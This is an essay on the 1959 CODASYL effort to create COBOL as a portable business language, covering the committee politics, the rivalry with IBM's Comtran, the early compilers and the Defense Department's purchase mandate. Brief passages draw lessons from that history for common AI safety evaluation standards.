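# COBOL and common AI safety standards: what the 1959 effort to create a portable business language shows

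## What was decided in 1959, and what problem was it meant to solve?

COBOL, short for Common Business-Oriented Language, is a programming language for handling business records such as payrolls, bank accounts and warehouse stock. A committee of American computer manufacturers and government agencies, sponsored by the US Defense Department, drew it up in 1959, and the Government Printing Office published the first version in April 1960. Companies and governments still run large systems written in it. The people who started the project wanted programs to be portable, so that one that worked on one manufacturer's computer would run on another's with little change. Business programs of the 1950s generally could not do that.

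### Why a program belonged to one make of computer

A computer carries out only the instructions built into its circuits. Each instruction is a code number, usually with the memory address of the data it acts on. In the 1950s manufacturers chose their own codes, so a number that made one machine add might make another print or do nothing. Machines also differed in how they stored figures and how they worked their tape units and printers. Tape and printing mattered a great deal in business work, where a program mostly reads records, changes a few figures and writes the records out again. IBM estimated in 1961 that input and output accounted for about forty per cent of the instructions in a typical machine-code program, according to an announcement reprinted in hopl.info's *COBOL*, an entry in an online history of programming languages. A company that moved to another make of computer therefore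 had to rewrite its payroll program, even if the pay calculations stayed the same.

A compiler takes over part of this work by translating readable statements, called source code, into the code numbers of a particular machine. A programmer might write ADD OVERTIME TO PAY instead of several numbered instructions. E. Wayne Martin and Dale Hall, in a 1960 survey excerpted on hopl.info, defined a compiler as a translating program "written for a particular computer", so ten kinds of computer need ten compilers. All ten can accept the same source code if their makers agree on which statements the language contains and what each one does. The document that records such an agreement is a specification, a written statement of what a product must accept, do or document.

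No such agreement existed for business programs. Martin and Hall listed Comtran among IBM's systems for commercial work, Flow-Matic at Sperry Rand, and BLESSED 220 at Burroughs. A customer who switched from machine code to one of these languages got a more readable program but still depended on the manufacturer about as much. Charles Katz of General Electric complained in October 1959 that every group building a compiler intended to produce the ultimate system and propose its own "common natural language".

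### What a change of computer cost

The usual evidence for the cost of rewriting programs is a 1959 survey of data processing installations, each consisting of a computer, its staff and its programs. Programming an installation cost $800,000 on average, and translating the programs for new hardware would cost another $600,000. Press's *Developing COBOL* takes the survey from Kurt Beyer's history *Grace Hopper and the Invention of the Information Age* (2009), as do other modern accounts, directly or indirectly. These accounts give the averages but not the number of installations or the spread of the answers, so the figures are a rough guide at best.

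Taken at face value, the figures mean that changing machines once cost three-quarters as much as writing the programs. An installation that changed once would have paid $1.4 million to have the same programs running. Katz mentioned installations that changed computers every two years. At that pace, converting existing programs to run on a different computer costs an average of $300,000 a year, and by the second change the owner has spent more on conversion than on writing the programs. A rival manufacturer also had to offer savings of more than $600,000 before a switch paid for itself, unless the present supplier's next model would have needed the same rewriting. This dependence on one supplier because switching costs too much is called lock-in. The survey also forecast far cheaper and faster conversion under a common language, but nobody yet had a common business language to try.

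The Defense Department had the problem many times over. Charles Phillips, who directed the data systems research staff in the office of an assistant secretary of defense, described its position in a September 1959 talk, which the trade magazine Computers and Automation (1960) printed. Leaving aside weapons systems, the department had around 225 general-purpose computers installed and about 175 more on order. Most of them did business work, chiefly the management of supplies. Civilian agencies had about 60, with some 30 on order. Phillips gave these costs for business computing alone:

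| $ million | Fiscal year 1959 | Fiscal year 1960 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer rental | 44 | 85 |
| Punched-card equipment rental | 40 | 35 |
| Programming | 15 or more | 29 |

He had no exact accounts of programming costs, so he used two rules of thumb: staff and supplies cost about as much as machine rental, and programming made up nearly two-thirds of the staff cost in a machine's first year.

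A much larger figure in circulation comes from Beyer's book, which says the department had spent over $200 million on programs for its computers. At Phillips's 1959 rate, spending that much would have taken more than thirteen years, and the department had fewer computers in the earlier years. The $200 million may include scientific and weapons programs, which Phillips left out. It may also be an extrapolation, because 225 computers at the survey's average of $800,000 come to $180 million. Phillips's estimate is safer to use because he gave it at the time, from the office that dealt with the matter, and explained how he reached it.

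When Phillips's staff examined older installations, they also found that programming was almost always behind schedule and its cost underestimated. Some commands wanted to end the incompatibility by making all their equipment identical, either by choosing one manufacturer's model or by writing a military specification and inviting bids. Phillips's office thought it was too early to standardise hardware. A common language would let the department keep using different machines, and Phillips presented it as "at least a temporary answer".

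### How the project reached the Pentagon

The proposal came from inside a manufacturer. In early March 1959 Mary Hawes, who managed software development at Electrodata, a Californian company that Burroughs had bought, telephoned Ed Block, the manager of Burroughs' computer centre in Philadelphia. Block (2005), in *A Superb Manager Indeed*, recalled that she asked him to organise a volunteer group to start on a common business language, and warned him that it was a "political hot potato". Her plan required users to accept the language as the standard way to program business problems, and manufacturers to write compilers for their own machines. Manufacturers had little reason to pay for compilers unless users would adopt the language, which users could not do until the compilers existed.

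Block invited people from IBM, Philco, RCA and the Navy, as well as Grace Hopper, the director of software development at Remington Rand Univac, whose group had built Flow-Matic. They met at the University of Pennsylvania, in the office of the computer scientist Saul Gorn, because it was neutral ground. Block remembered a meeting in late March that reached no conclusions and another about two weeks later, presumably the 8 April meeting that Phillips described.

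By Phillips's account, the group observed that Flow-Matic, Comtran and AIMACO, which an Air Force command was developing, were remarkably alike. A common specification therefore looked feasible. There was a precedent in ALGOL, a language for mathematical work that American and European committees had agreed on at Zurich in 1958. Getting competitors to cooperate was harder. According to Block, Hopper said near the end of the second meeting that the only way to proceed was to persuade Phillips to call the users and manufacturers together. Phillips had no stake in any manufacturer, and an invitation from his office would put some pressure on all of them. Gene Smith of the Navy's Bureau of Ships agreed to speak to him.

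Phillips readily took up the idea, and later told his audience that the department was embarrassed not to have had it first. Block was writing 46 years after the event and may have misremembered who said what. But he says the group wanted a neutral sponsor that the manufacturers could not ignore, which is also the reason Phillips gave in 1959.

### What the Pentagon meeting settled

About 40 representatives of users, manufacturers and consultants met at the Pentagon on 28 and 29 May 1959. Phillips reported complete agreement that the need for a portable business language was urgent and general agreement that one could be created, though views differed on how long it would take and how hard it would be. There were many opinions about the language itself, but the meeting agreed on three requirements: it must be open to continuous change, it must describe the business problem without reference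 to any particular machine, and it should use simple English instead of symbols as far as possible.

The National Bureau of Standards' *CODASYL COBOL Journal of Development 1968* (1969) gives the meeting's general objective, then lists the situations in which users stood to gain. The Defense Department was concerned with the first, that systems developed for existing computers should be able to run on future, more powerful computers of any manufacturer "with a minimum of conversion costs". The founders wanted cheaper conversion but did not promise that it would be free. They also wanted documentation that made programs easy to alter, and a language that would help installations take on inexperienced programmers when work piled up.

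The meeting divided the work among three committees with different time frames. A short-range committee, under Joseph Wegstein of the National Bureau of Standards, had until early September to report. An intermediate-range committee under Gene Smith would refine the result, working into 1961. A long-range committee would look for a universal language to replace both the business language and ALGOL. It still had no chairman when Phillips spoke in September. On 4 June the steering committee named the effort CODASYL, the Conference (or Committee) on Data Systems Languages, and agreed to form an executive committee. Phillips chaired the executive committee, with Hopper and Robert Bemer of IBM as technical advisers.

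Accounts differ on the short-range committee's orders. Its official task was to study the strengths and weaknesses of existing business compilers, which did not explicitly include designing a new language. Phillips added in Computers and Automation that it was to come up with a composite of the existing systems "or something else that will work". In 1969, the National Bureau of Standards said the committee had been told to take the best of Flow-Matic, AIMACO and IBM's language and produce something superior to all three. Phillips is the better source because he spoke while the committee was still at work, and he expected its product to have compromises and deficiencies that the later committees would correct. The 1969 account seems to describe what the committee went on to do rather than what it was told to do.

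The meeting endorsed the idea of a common language, set some requirements and organised the work. It did not approve a design; the short-range committee spent the rest of the year drafting one. It also did not require anyone to use the result. Phillips reported that the manufacturers had agreed to supply compilers, and the department later backed that promise with a purchasing rule.

The meeting also did not create a formal standard, meaning a specification adopted by a recognised body for common use. CODASYL published COBOL-60 and its successors as specifications, and the National Bureau of Standards warned readers not to treat any of them as official standards. The authority to set those lay with Committee X3 of the national standards institute, which Phillips later chaired, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Charles A. Phillips* (1995). The first national COBOL standard came in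 1968, so buyers and manufacturers worked without one for nine years after the Pentagon meeting.

### The question for AI

Companies that develop AI models run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Each company makes many of its own choices about which tests to run and how, so it is hard for a customer or a government to compare results between companies. Could a common specification for evaluations, or for safety measures more generally, work across developers? And could a large buyer get them to adopt it, as the Defense Department did with COBOL?

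Most of the COBOL vocabulary also applies to AI safety. An AI safety specification would state in writing what a developer must test, do or document, and it would become a standard once a recognised body adopted it. Lock-in would mean that a customer had built so much around one developer's model that switching to another would cost too much. Conformance means that a product does what the specification requires, as when a compiler translates the language as specified. A developer might conform to an AI safety specification by running the required tests as specified, but its model could still be unsafe.

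A payroll program is portable if it runs on another maker's computer with little change. This is easy to check, because the pay cheques should come out the same. An AI test is portable if evaluators can run it on another developer's model and the result means the same thing. Evaluators cannot check this by comparing scores, because two models can legitimately get different scores on the same test.

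## How did competing manufacturers agree on one language?

The Pentagon meeting left the design of the language to Joseph Wegstein's short-range committee. Six manufacturers sent members: Burroughs, IBM, Minneapolis-Honeywell, RCA, Sylvania, and Sperry Rand, which made the Univac computers. The government members came from the Air Force's Air Materiel Command, the Navy's David Taylor Model Basin, and the National Bureau of Standards, where Wegstein worked. Private companies that used computers were not represented on the committee.

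### What each side wanted

*The World's First COBOL Compilers* (Lawson and Bromberg, 1997) describes the work from inside two rival firms. Howard Bromberg sat on the committee for RCA, and Harold Lawson helped write the compiler for the Univac II. According to Bromberg, IBM's competitors all thought a common language was a marvellous idea, because it would let them tell customers they were just as good as IBM. Each manufacturer also brought the verbs, constants and formats that would show its own machine "in the best light", and the members fought hard over them. For example, Sperry Rand's representative wanted the language to provide for binary machines, and Bromberg did not.

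The government members, like other users, had trouble working across different makes of computer. John Jones of the Air Materiel Command wrote in a 1960 paper, excerpted in hopl.info's *AIMACO*, that the command wanted AIMACO to help managers and programmers understand each other better, make systems quicker to write and easier to modify, and allow direct comparison of different makes of computer. Before he joined the industry, Bromberg ran submarine reactor calculations for the Navy, whose only Univac was overbooked. No other make could run the programs, so his team moved into the Univac factory in Philadelphia and used new machines that were still on the test floor.

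Nobody on the committee had much experience with the kind of work the language was meant for, and Bromberg doubted that any member had ever written a payroll program. So the members asked customers what their programs did.

### Why the technically better language lost

At a meeting on 23 and 24 June 1959, the committee agreed to review nine existing systems, but it mainly examined Flow-Matic, AIMACO and IBM's Comtran. Honeywell's FACT came into the discussion in October. The dates of first use below come from Robert Bemer of IBM, whose group designed Comtran.

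| Language | Owner | In use | Strengths | Drawbacks as a common language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-Matic | Sperry Rand | 1958 | English verbs and names; data described apart from the instructions | Built for Univac computers |
| AIMACO | Air Materiel Command | 1960 | Close to Flow-Matic; intended for both Univac and IBM machines | IBM version dropped in favour of COBOL |
| Comtran | IBM | 1960 | Formulas, conditions, compact descriptions of data | No variable-length fields; IBM's own product |
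| FACT | Honeywell | 1961 | Sorting, report writing, input editing, variable-length records | Built for the Honeywell 800 |

Lawson remembered AIMACO producing code for the IBM 705 as well as for Univac machines. But Jones wrote in 1960 that the command had planned a 705 version and changed its plans when COBOL appeared. Jones is the better source because he was describing his own organisation's work at the time.

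FACT offered business programmers the most. Honeywell advertised it in April 1960, in an ad reprinted on hopl.info, as the first business compiler to cover all four strengths in the table. To update a file, a programmer named the two input files and the rule for matching their records, and the compiler generated the instructions to read and match them. The intermediate-range committee was so impressed that it passed a resolution to base COBOL on FACT.

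The resolution to adopt FACT would have discarded the draft that the short-range committee had submitted in September. The draft's defenders got the resolution overturned. They could point out that Honeywell had designed FACT without portability in mind, that other manufacturers and users had not agreed to it, and that nobody could demonstrate it running. COBOL had no compiler either, but it drew heavily on Flow-Matic, which Univac customers were already using, and this was good evidence that a COBOL compiler would work. RCA's Bromberg also had a commercial reason to block FACT, because RCA had started on a COBOL compiler and would have lost that work.

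Sorting and report writing, which Honeywell had specified for FACT in 1959, entered COBOL in 1963, about three years after the first version. The acknowledgement that CODASYL asked every COBOL manual to print credited only Flow-Matic and Comtran in 1961, but the 1968 text also credits FACT. The wait for these features was a real drawback for users, though a smaller one than having no common language.

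### Keeping the language out of IBM's hands

IBM already had a strong position in scientific programming through Fortran, and it planned to offer Comtran to other manufacturers and users on the same terms. Burt Grad, who joined Bemer's group at IBM in February 1960, had the strong impression that the other manufacturers would not let IBM own the commercial language as well. Grad was not in the committee's debates and heard about them from IBM colleagues, but Bromberg, on the other side, gave much the same account. When asked whether the first COBOL compilers had spurred competition between RCA and Univac, Bromberg replied, "There was only one competition. IBM."

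Jean Sammet, who represented Sylvania and later wrote a detailed history of the project, said in 1981 that some members, herself included, had a "strong anti-IBM bias". The committee left out some features of IBM's Comtran language so that IBM would not appear to have dominated the design. When Roy Goldfinger of IBM came to a subcommittee meeting to argue for algebraic expressions, Grace Hopper sent the committee a memo restating Sperry Rand's case for a language based on English.

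Even so, COBOL adopted some of IBM's ideas. hopl.info's *COMTRAN* traces four parts of COBOL to IBM's Comtran language: the grouping of data items into levels, the PICTURE clause that describes a data item, the more elaborate IF statements, and the COMPUTE statement for formulas. Hopper claimed in 1980 that COBOL-60 was 95 per cent Flow-Matic. Flow-Matic was her own group's work, and the features traced to Comtran make her figure hard to believe. Sammet named both Flow-Matic and Comtran as the major influences.

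The members settled some of their differences by accepting both sides' proposals. In the argument over formulas, one camp wanted programmers to write "add A to B giving C" and the other wanted "C = A + B". Bemer considered the question trivial. COBOL ended up with both forms, which let programmers choose but gave every compiler writer more to implement.

### Six people write the text

The full committee was too large to make quick progress. Bromberg, frustrated by the slow decisions, bought a marble tombstone, had COBOL carved on it and shipped it to Charles Phillips at the Pentagon. A subcommittee of six eventually did most of the writing, and the full committee reviewed and modified the result. The six were William Selden and Gertrude Tierney of IBM, Bromberg and Norman Discount of RCA, and Sammet and Vernon Reeves of Sylvania. Sammet also chaired the subcommittee that developed the language's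 statements, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Jean E. Sammet*.

Two of the six people who drafted the final text worked for IBM, and none worked for Sperry Rand. IBM's employees therefore wrote a good part of the language, although its rivals may have kept the company from owning it. Because Hopper's staff at Sperry Rand did not draft the final text, Flow-Matic's influence cannot be attributed to them.

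The executive committee approved the specification on 8 January 1960. Sammet later estimated that the committee's work took two to four person-years, according to a review of her history on hopl.info. The first compiling program had taken about 20 person-years. Agreeing on the text therefore took much less work than each manufacturer then had to put into a compiler.

### How four divisions made a program portable

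Because no specification could remove the differences between computers, the committee divided a program into four parts, called divisions, and put most of the machine-dependent details in the environment division, which describes the computer and its equipment. The identification division names the program, the data division describes the records, and the procedure division gives the steps to carry out. The idea of describing data separately came from Flow-Matic, and Bemer credited his IBM group with adding the environment division, so the arrangement combined the work of the two main rivals.

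The payroll program below reads each employee's hours, hourly rate and deductions from one tape and writes the net pay to another. The names of the computer and tape units are illustrative. The notes on the right mark what a programmer would have to change to run the program on another make of computer.

```
IDENTIFICATION DIVISION.
PROGRAM-ID. PAYROLL.

ENVIRONMENT DIVISION.
CONFIGURATION SECTION.
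SOURCE-COMPUTER. RCA-501.                  <- changes
OBJECT-COMPUTER. RCA-501.                  <- changes
INPUT-OUTPUT SECTION.
FILE-CONTROL.
    SELECT TIME-FILE ASSIGN TO TAPE-1.     <- changes
    SELECT PAY-FILE ASSIGN TO TAPE-2.      <- changes

DATA DIVISION.
FILE SECTION.
FD  TIME-FILE LABEL RECORDS ARE STANDARD
    DATA RECORD IS TIME-RECORD.
01  TIME-RECORD.
    02  EMPLOYEE    PICTURE 9(6).
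    02  HOURS       PICTURE 99.            <- may change
    02  RATE        PICTURE 99V99.         <- may change
    02  DEDUCTIONS  PICTURE 999V99.        <- may change
FD  PAY-FILE LABEL RECORDS ARE STANDARD
    DATA RECORD IS PAY-RECORD.
01  PAY-RECORD.
    02  PAYEE       PICTURE 9(6).
    02  NET         PICTURE 9(4)V99.       <- may change
WORKING-STORAGE SECTION.
77  GROSS           PICTURE 9(4)V99.       <- may change

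PROCEDURE DIVISION.
BEGIN-RUN.
    OPEN INPUT TIME-FILE OUTPUT PAY-FILE.
NEXT-EMPLOYEE.
    READ TIME-FILE AT END GO TO FINISH.
    MULTIPLY HOURS BY RATE GIVING GROSS.
    SUBTRACT DEDUCTIONS FROM GROSS GIVING NET.
    MOVE EMPLOYEE TO PAYEE.
    WRITE PAY-RECORD.
    GO TO NEXT-EMPLOYEE.
FINISH.
    CLOSE TIME-FILE PAY-FILE.
    STOP RUN.
```

Someone who worked 40 hours at $2.50 an hour has a gross pay of $100.00, and after $18.00 of deductions the program writes $82.00. The SUBTRACT sentence that takes the deductions from gross pay is an example from IBM's *Common Business Oriented Language (COBOL) General Information* (1961), which also explains how a compiler handles it. The compiler looks up the verb in its list of COBOL words and finds the machine instructions for that operation. It then gets the size and form of each named item from the data division and adds the instructions needed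 to fetch and store it. The programmer's sentence contains no instruction codes or memory addresses, so it doesn't need to change when the program is moved to a different machine.

In the environment division, the programmer has to name the new computer and its tape units. CODASYL's own assessment of how well each division carried over, published by the National Bureau of Standards, was that this one would normally need at least a partial rewrite. The division usually ran to only three or four paragraphs, so the rewrite took little effort.

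The data division mostly carries over from one computer to another. PICTURE 99V99 means two digits, an assumed decimal point and two more digits on any machine. But some computers stored each decimal digit separately in fields of any length, while others used fixed-length words and offered more than one way to represent a number. A programmer moving a program between them might have to add a clause to the numeric items to specify which form to use.

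The procedure division of this program needs no changes, but a longer program might. Computers differed in whether they sorted letters or digits first, so comparing two part numbers could give different results on different machines. Compilers could also differ in how many digits they kept in the middle of a calculation. Suppose a program divides $100 by 3, multiplies the result by 3 and rounds to the nearest cent. A compiler that keeps two decimal places gives $99.99, and one that keeps four gives $100.00. The program runs with either compiler, but the first makes the pay cheque a cent short. CODASYL warned users about both problems, and about features that some compilers lacked.

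People writing a common AI evaluation would similarly have to decide which settings are part of the test and must stay fixed, and which depend on the developer's system and may change.

### The demonstration of December 1960

RCA and Univac wrote their compilers while the committee was still changing the language. The committee met every month or six weeks, and its members sometimes came back with major changes. Lawson said the basic structure of the Univac compiler survived and that most changes affected details. The first COBOL program ran on an RCA 501 on 17 August 1960.

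On 6 December, CODASYL's executive committee watched the RCA 501 compile and run COBOL at Cherry Hill, New Jersey, and the next day it watched a Univac II do the same in Philadelphia. Lawson remembered one program running on both machines. Bromberg remembered at least two, both real customer programs, including one from US Steel. The programmers made what Lawson called "very minor changes" between the machines, but he did not specify the changes and no longer had the source code. History of Information's *Grace Hopper and Colleagues Introduce COBOL* likewise describes "essentially the same program". The language's design suggests that the changes were mostly in the environment division, but this is a guess.

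Fortran had probably done this before COBOL. Lawson acknowledged that a Fortran compiler for Philco's computer seems to have been working by about April 1960, so the December event was a first only for business languages.

The demonstration was also a fairly easy test. Both teams had the material in advance and worked on getting it through their compilers, and Lawson recalled that the material did not use every feature of the language. The test showed that two competitors could compile the same business program from one specification, but not that any other program would move between their machines as easily. The government did not begin formal compiler testing until later.

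Compiling was slow. Bromberg thought the demonstration program took an hour to an hour and a half to compile on the RCA machine, and he told his managers to explain each phase slowly because he did not know when the compiler would finish. Lawson estimated that on the Univac II even an empty program took eight to ten minutes, and one of reasonable size took half an hour or more. The Univac II's memory held only 2,000 words of 12 characters each, so the compiler kept most of its work on tape. It could run through the tapes about 60 times for one program, sorting and merging the pieces.

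### Defects and revisions

The first specification, COBOL-60, was not precise enough. Charles Katz of General Electric warned that nobody could interpret it unambiguously, and Bromberg said that everybody raced to produce "his interpretation" of it. The committee had to revise it thoroughly. By March 1963 the rules for forming a valid statement were reportedly as exact as those of ALGOL, the mathematical language, but it was still unclear what certain statements should do. Ambiguity about what a statement does is more dangerous for portability, because two compilers can accept the same program and give different results.

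COBOL compilers became faster, but unevenly. A Navy evaluation in 1962 found that they processed 3 to 11 statements a minute. At those rates, a 1,000-statement program took about 1.5 to 5.5 hours to compile, and had to be compiled again after each correction. By mid-1964 the range was 11 to 1,000 statements a minute. The cost of compiling varied from $0.23 to $18.91 per statement, so a customer's experience of COBOL depended heavily on its compiler and computer.

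CODASYL set up a maintenance committee, in which users and manufacturers met together but voted separately, and published three revisions in five years.

| Version | Main changes | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|
| COBOL-61 | Reorganised procedure division; features divided into Required and Elective | Not completely compatible with COBOL-60 |
| COBOL-61 Extended (1963) | Sorting, report writing, arithmetic that stores several results at once | Generally compatible with COBOL-61, though some statements changed form |
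| COBOL-65 | Mass storage files, better handling of tables; Required and Elective labels dropped | Built on the 1963 version, with additions and modifications |

To call its compiler a proper COBOL-61 compiler, a manufacturer had to include at least the Required features, as far as its hardware allowed. It could put off the Elective ones. This helped smaller manufacturers get a compiler out, but it also meant that two proper compilers could accept different programs. The revisions caused problems for users too. The official COBOL-61 text promised to take account of their investment in existing programs, but added that only the individual compiler makers could guarantee that this investment would be protected.

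### Was it design by committee?

Many people at the time thought the language was a poor compromise. Bemer called the September 1959 draft a "hodgepodge", and even Wegstein said it had rough spots. Some members found the language too complex and others too simple. A working committee of the British Computer Society studied it in late 1960 and would not recommend it as it stood. Fletcher Jones, the president of Computer Sciences Corporation, said in 1963 that most people he had asked ranked COBOL below FACT, Comtran and the military language JOVIAL for ease of use and power. His company had developed FACT, so he was not neutral, but the complaints about ambiguity and slow compilers were not matters of taste.

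The committee defended the specification as something people could use. Bromberg conceded that it could have been more elegant, but said that it came out early, it worked, and people could "kick the tires". He also thought the committee would have lost its funding if it had asked for two years to do the job properly. The members accepted compromises partly because they expected the other committees to replace the language within a year or two. Betty Holberton, one of the members, doubted that at the time. By 1962 the successors to those committees had produced an experimental language based on decision tables and an abstract "information algebra", and neither replaced COBOL.

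Sammet concluded that designers badly need experience with real users and real compilers before they freeze a specification, and that users should be more involved from the start. She thought many members would have refused to work to that timetable if they had known how long COBOL would last. But she also believed that freezing the specification early prevented separate dialects like those of Fortran, and made the later national standard much easier to write. She may have overstated this, given the Elective features and the differences between early compilers, though Bromberg agreed that the core was the same in all of them.

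Fortran is the best evidence that a committee was not necessary. IBM designed it alone, and other manufacturers adopted it anyway. IBM's Comtran might have spread the same way, and it was probably more consistent than COBOL. But in 1959 IBM's competitors preferred to write compilers for a worse language that nobody owned rather than let IBM control a second major one. A leading AI developer that offered its own safety tests as the common specification could meet the same resistance, even if the tests were good.

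## How did the Defense Department get manufacturers to supply COBOL?

The manufacturers had agreed in 1959 to supply COBOL compilers, but a company lost nothing by breaking the agreement. The Defense Department changed this with a purchase mandate, a customer's rule that it will buy only products that meet a stated specification.

### What the rule required

In *Programming Languages*, her 1969 history of the field, Sammet wrote that a manufacturer needed a COBOL compiler to sell or rent computers to federal agencies, unless it could "clearly demonstrate" that the class of problems in question did not require one. She was paraphrasing what the government "essentially said" through direct and indirect pressure, so officials may have applied some of that pressure without a written rule. Popular accounts omit the exemption and say the department refused to buy or lease any computer without COBOL.

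Daphne Kilner described the rule in a British magazine in September 1962, in a report excerpted on hopl.info. She wrote that the department insisted that every computer it purchased be able to implement COBOL, and she mentioned neither rentals nor an exemption. Kilner attributed the demand to the Defense Department, while Sammet attributed it to the federal government as a whole. Sammet is the better source for the rule's terms, because she had worked on COBOL from the start and Kilner was following events from Britain. Given the date of Kilner's report, the department must have been applying the rule by the summer of 1962. It can hardly have done so before April 1960, when it first had a printed specification.

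Manufacturers had to prove that they qualified for the exemption. A company could easily make the case for a machine meant for missile calculations, but had almost no case for one meant for stock control. Most of the department's general-purpose computers did business work, so the exemption probably covered few of the machines that mattered for COBOL. The rule was otherwise mild. As Sammet described it, the manufacturer had to have a compiler, but even a very slow one was acceptable, and nobody had to write programs in COBOL.

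*Programming Languages and Standardization in Command and Control* (Haverty and Patrick, 1963), a study by the research institute RAND for the Air Force, defined standardising as "applying political and/or economic sanctions to enforce usage of a standard", which the department was already doing with COBOL. Haverty and Patrick thought it was too early to do this with any programming language, because the industry had not yet settled more basic standards, such as those for character sets and tape formats. They wanted planning to start at once and suggested partial standards in the meantime. Their caution was technically reasonable, since differences in character sets did cause trouble for COBOL users, but a buyer that waited for the basic standards would have kept paying to rewrite its programs.

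### How the manufacturers responded

By September 1960 five more manufacturers (Bendix, Control Data, General Electric, National Cash Register and Philco) had joined CODASYL, and all eleven represented there had announced COBOL compilers. But according to Sammet, only RCA and Sperry Rand's Univac division ever implemented the 1960 version of the language.

RCA and Univac probably did not need the rule. RCA was already working on its compiler in the autumn of 1959, before the specification was finished. Univac had a head start because its programmers could write their compiler in Flow-Matic, which already ran on their machine. Lawson and Bromberg recalled that four senior designers worked on the Univac compiler directly under Grace Hopper, with a group of junior programmers that included Lawson.

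The Air Force's Air Materiel Command set out to write its own COBOL compiler rather than wait for a manufacturer. It had a major data system due to move to the Univac 1105, and in April 1960 it assigned eight of its own people to what John Jones, who described the project that year, called a "crash effort." They chose a minimum version of the language and reused the input and output parts of AIMACO, the command's earlier language. Customers with this kind of skill could get COBOL even if the manufacturer was reluctant, but probably few had eight experienced compiler writers to spare. Manufacturers could also hire independent software companies, such as Computer Sciences Corporation, which wrote the COBOL-61 compiler for the Philco 2000.

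General Electric and IBM first planned to include COBOL in languages of their own. Charles Katz, who had complained in 1959 that every group was proposing its own common language, did this work at General Electric. His General Compiler, or GECOM, ran on the GE-225 computer. He described its source language as having four parts: ALGOL for mathematics, COBOL for business, a language for decision tables, and another for sorting, reports and file maintenance. Katz designed the compiler so that programmers could add or remove languages. A manufacturer could hope to sell such a machine to both engineers and accountants.

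The result, GECOM, was a poor substitute for COBOL. Sammet found that it left out several COBOL verbs, limited data names to 12 characters, and made programmers describe their data in a fixed layout on a printed form. It also added floating-point arithmetic and eight mathematical functions. A programmer moving the payroll program shown earlier to a GE-225 would have had to redo at least the data descriptions. A program that used the added functions would have been hard to move to another manufacturer's machine. Sammet concluded that GECOM was too unlike COBOL to count even as a dialect. The department had no formal compiler test then, so it had no settled way to decide whether such a product met its rule.

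IBM had stronger reasons because it had a finished rival to COBOL, called Comtran. Grad remembered that IBM's staff considered Comtran better and more consistent than COBOL and kept planning Comtran compilers during 1960. Incorporating COBOL into Comtran would have let IBM respond to the department while keeping the language it preferred. It would also have encouraged customers to use features that no other manufacturer supported, whether or not IBM intended this.

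In April 1961 IBM announced a COBOL compiler for the 1401, its small-to-medium business computer, with first deliveries due in early 1962. It was also developing COBOL for seven other models. In the announcement, reprinted on hopl.info, IBM presented COBOL as a way to save programming time. It advertised compatibility between the 1401 and its own larger 1410, but had little reason to advertise that COBOL might also help customers switch to another manufacturer.

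In late 1962, about two and a half years after the first COBOL specification was published, IBM announced that COBOL would be its primary development language and that it would stop work on Comtran. Grad called this a marketing decision, which IBM made because "the pressure from DoD particularly was too strong". He was speaking decades later, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the department's role in defeating his own group's language.

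### How large a buyer did it take?

Kilner called the Defense Department "by far the largest owner of computers in the USA". Charles Phillips's 1959 figures, which include civilian agencies, add up to about 285 general-purpose federal computers installed and 205 on order, enough to increase the government's stock by about 70 per cent. That growth mattered to manufacturers because a purchase rule applies only to new machines. The figures do not give the government's share of the whole market, which was probably well under half, since banks, insurers and industrial companies were also renting computers.

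The rule could work even if the department did not have a majority share of the market. A manufacturer only had to expect more profit from sales to the department than a compiler would cost. Haverty and Patrick wrote that producing a modern compiler, documenting it and supporting its first use in the field easily cost more than $500,000. Maintenance then took at least two programmers, who together cost $40,000 a year, and about another $40,000 a year in machine time. Over five years, that comes to $900,000, or $180,000 a year.

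Assuming a manufacturer kept 20 cents of profit from each dollar of rental, it would need $900,000 a year in rentals to pay for the compiler. Phillips expected the department to spend $85 million on renting computers for business work in fiscal year 1960, so just over 1 per cent of that spending would have been enough. Haverty and Patrick warned that writing a compiler for a computer that did not yet exist could cost two or three times as much. If the initial cost tripled, the manufacturer would need a little over 2 per cent of the department's spending to break even.

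IBM had to provide compilers for eight models, and at the same prices it would need about 8.5 per cent of the department's rentals to cover their cost. As the leading manufacturer, it almost certainly had more than that, so the cost of writing compilers cannot explain its reluctance. IBM had more to fear from what COBOL might do to the rest of its business.

### The manufacturer's choice as a formula

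A manufacturer faced with the rule had to compare three amounts. It would comply if

G > C + L

where G is the profit on the sales it would otherwise lose, C is the cost of compliance, and L is the profit it loses as customers become free to leave. L is a net figure. A company that wins more business from other manufacturers' customers than it loses from its own has a negative L.

The table compares a dominant manufacturer that has eight models with a small rival that has one. The compiler costs follow Haverty and Patrick, and all the other numbers are invented. Figures are in millions of dollars over five years.

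| | Dominant manufacturer | Small rival |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on government sales (G) | 40 | 2 |
| Cost of compilers (C) | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| Profit on private customers before the rule | 200 | 10 |
| Profit lost when 5% of them leave | 10 | 0.5 |
| Profit won from other manufacturers' customers | 0 | 2 |
| Net loss from freer customers (L) | 10 | −1.5 |
| C + L | 17.2 | −0.6 |

Both companies comply. The dominant manufacturer gives up $17.2 million to keep $40 million. The rival keeps its $2 million of government profit and gains another $0.6 million, because the $2 million it wins from the dominant company's customers is more than it spends on a compiler and loses when its own customers leave.

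If there were no rule, both companies would keep their government profit without doing anything. The rule therefore costs the dominant manufacturer $17.2 million and earns the rival $0.6 million. The rival could not earn this money by supplying COBOL on its own; it gains because the government forces its larger competitor to supply COBOL too. The dominant company's customers can move their programs easily only if the programs are written in COBOL, and they cannot write them in COBOL until that company supplies a compiler.

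The answer depends heavily on how many customers would leave. With these numbers, the dominant manufacturer does better to give up its government sales if complying would lose it more than 16.4 per cent of its private business, because L then exceeds $32.8 million. It can also comply but reduce L by adding its own features to COBOL. If half of the customers who would have left come to depend on those features, L falls from $10 million to $5 million. On this reckoning, General Electric's GECOM and IBM's first plan for Comtran make commercial sense, even if their designers had only technical reasons for them.

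IBM's rivals wanted its customers. In a 1965 brochure, Honeywell told data processing managers that incompatible programs were a major problem when switching makes of computer, and recommended COBOL as a way to save money. For companies leaving the 1400 series, IBM's line of smaller computers, it also offered Liberator, a technique for converting their existing programs directly in a single step. IBM could therefore lose customers even without COBOL, so only the additional departures caused by COBOL belong in L.

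Many customers also stayed with the same manufacturer. In 1980, the GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, described federal agencies that outgrew a computer and had to decide whether to buy a larger compatible one from the same manufacturer without letting others bid. Such lock-in was still a problem after 20 years of COBOL, which suggests that the dominant manufacturer lost less than it might have feared.

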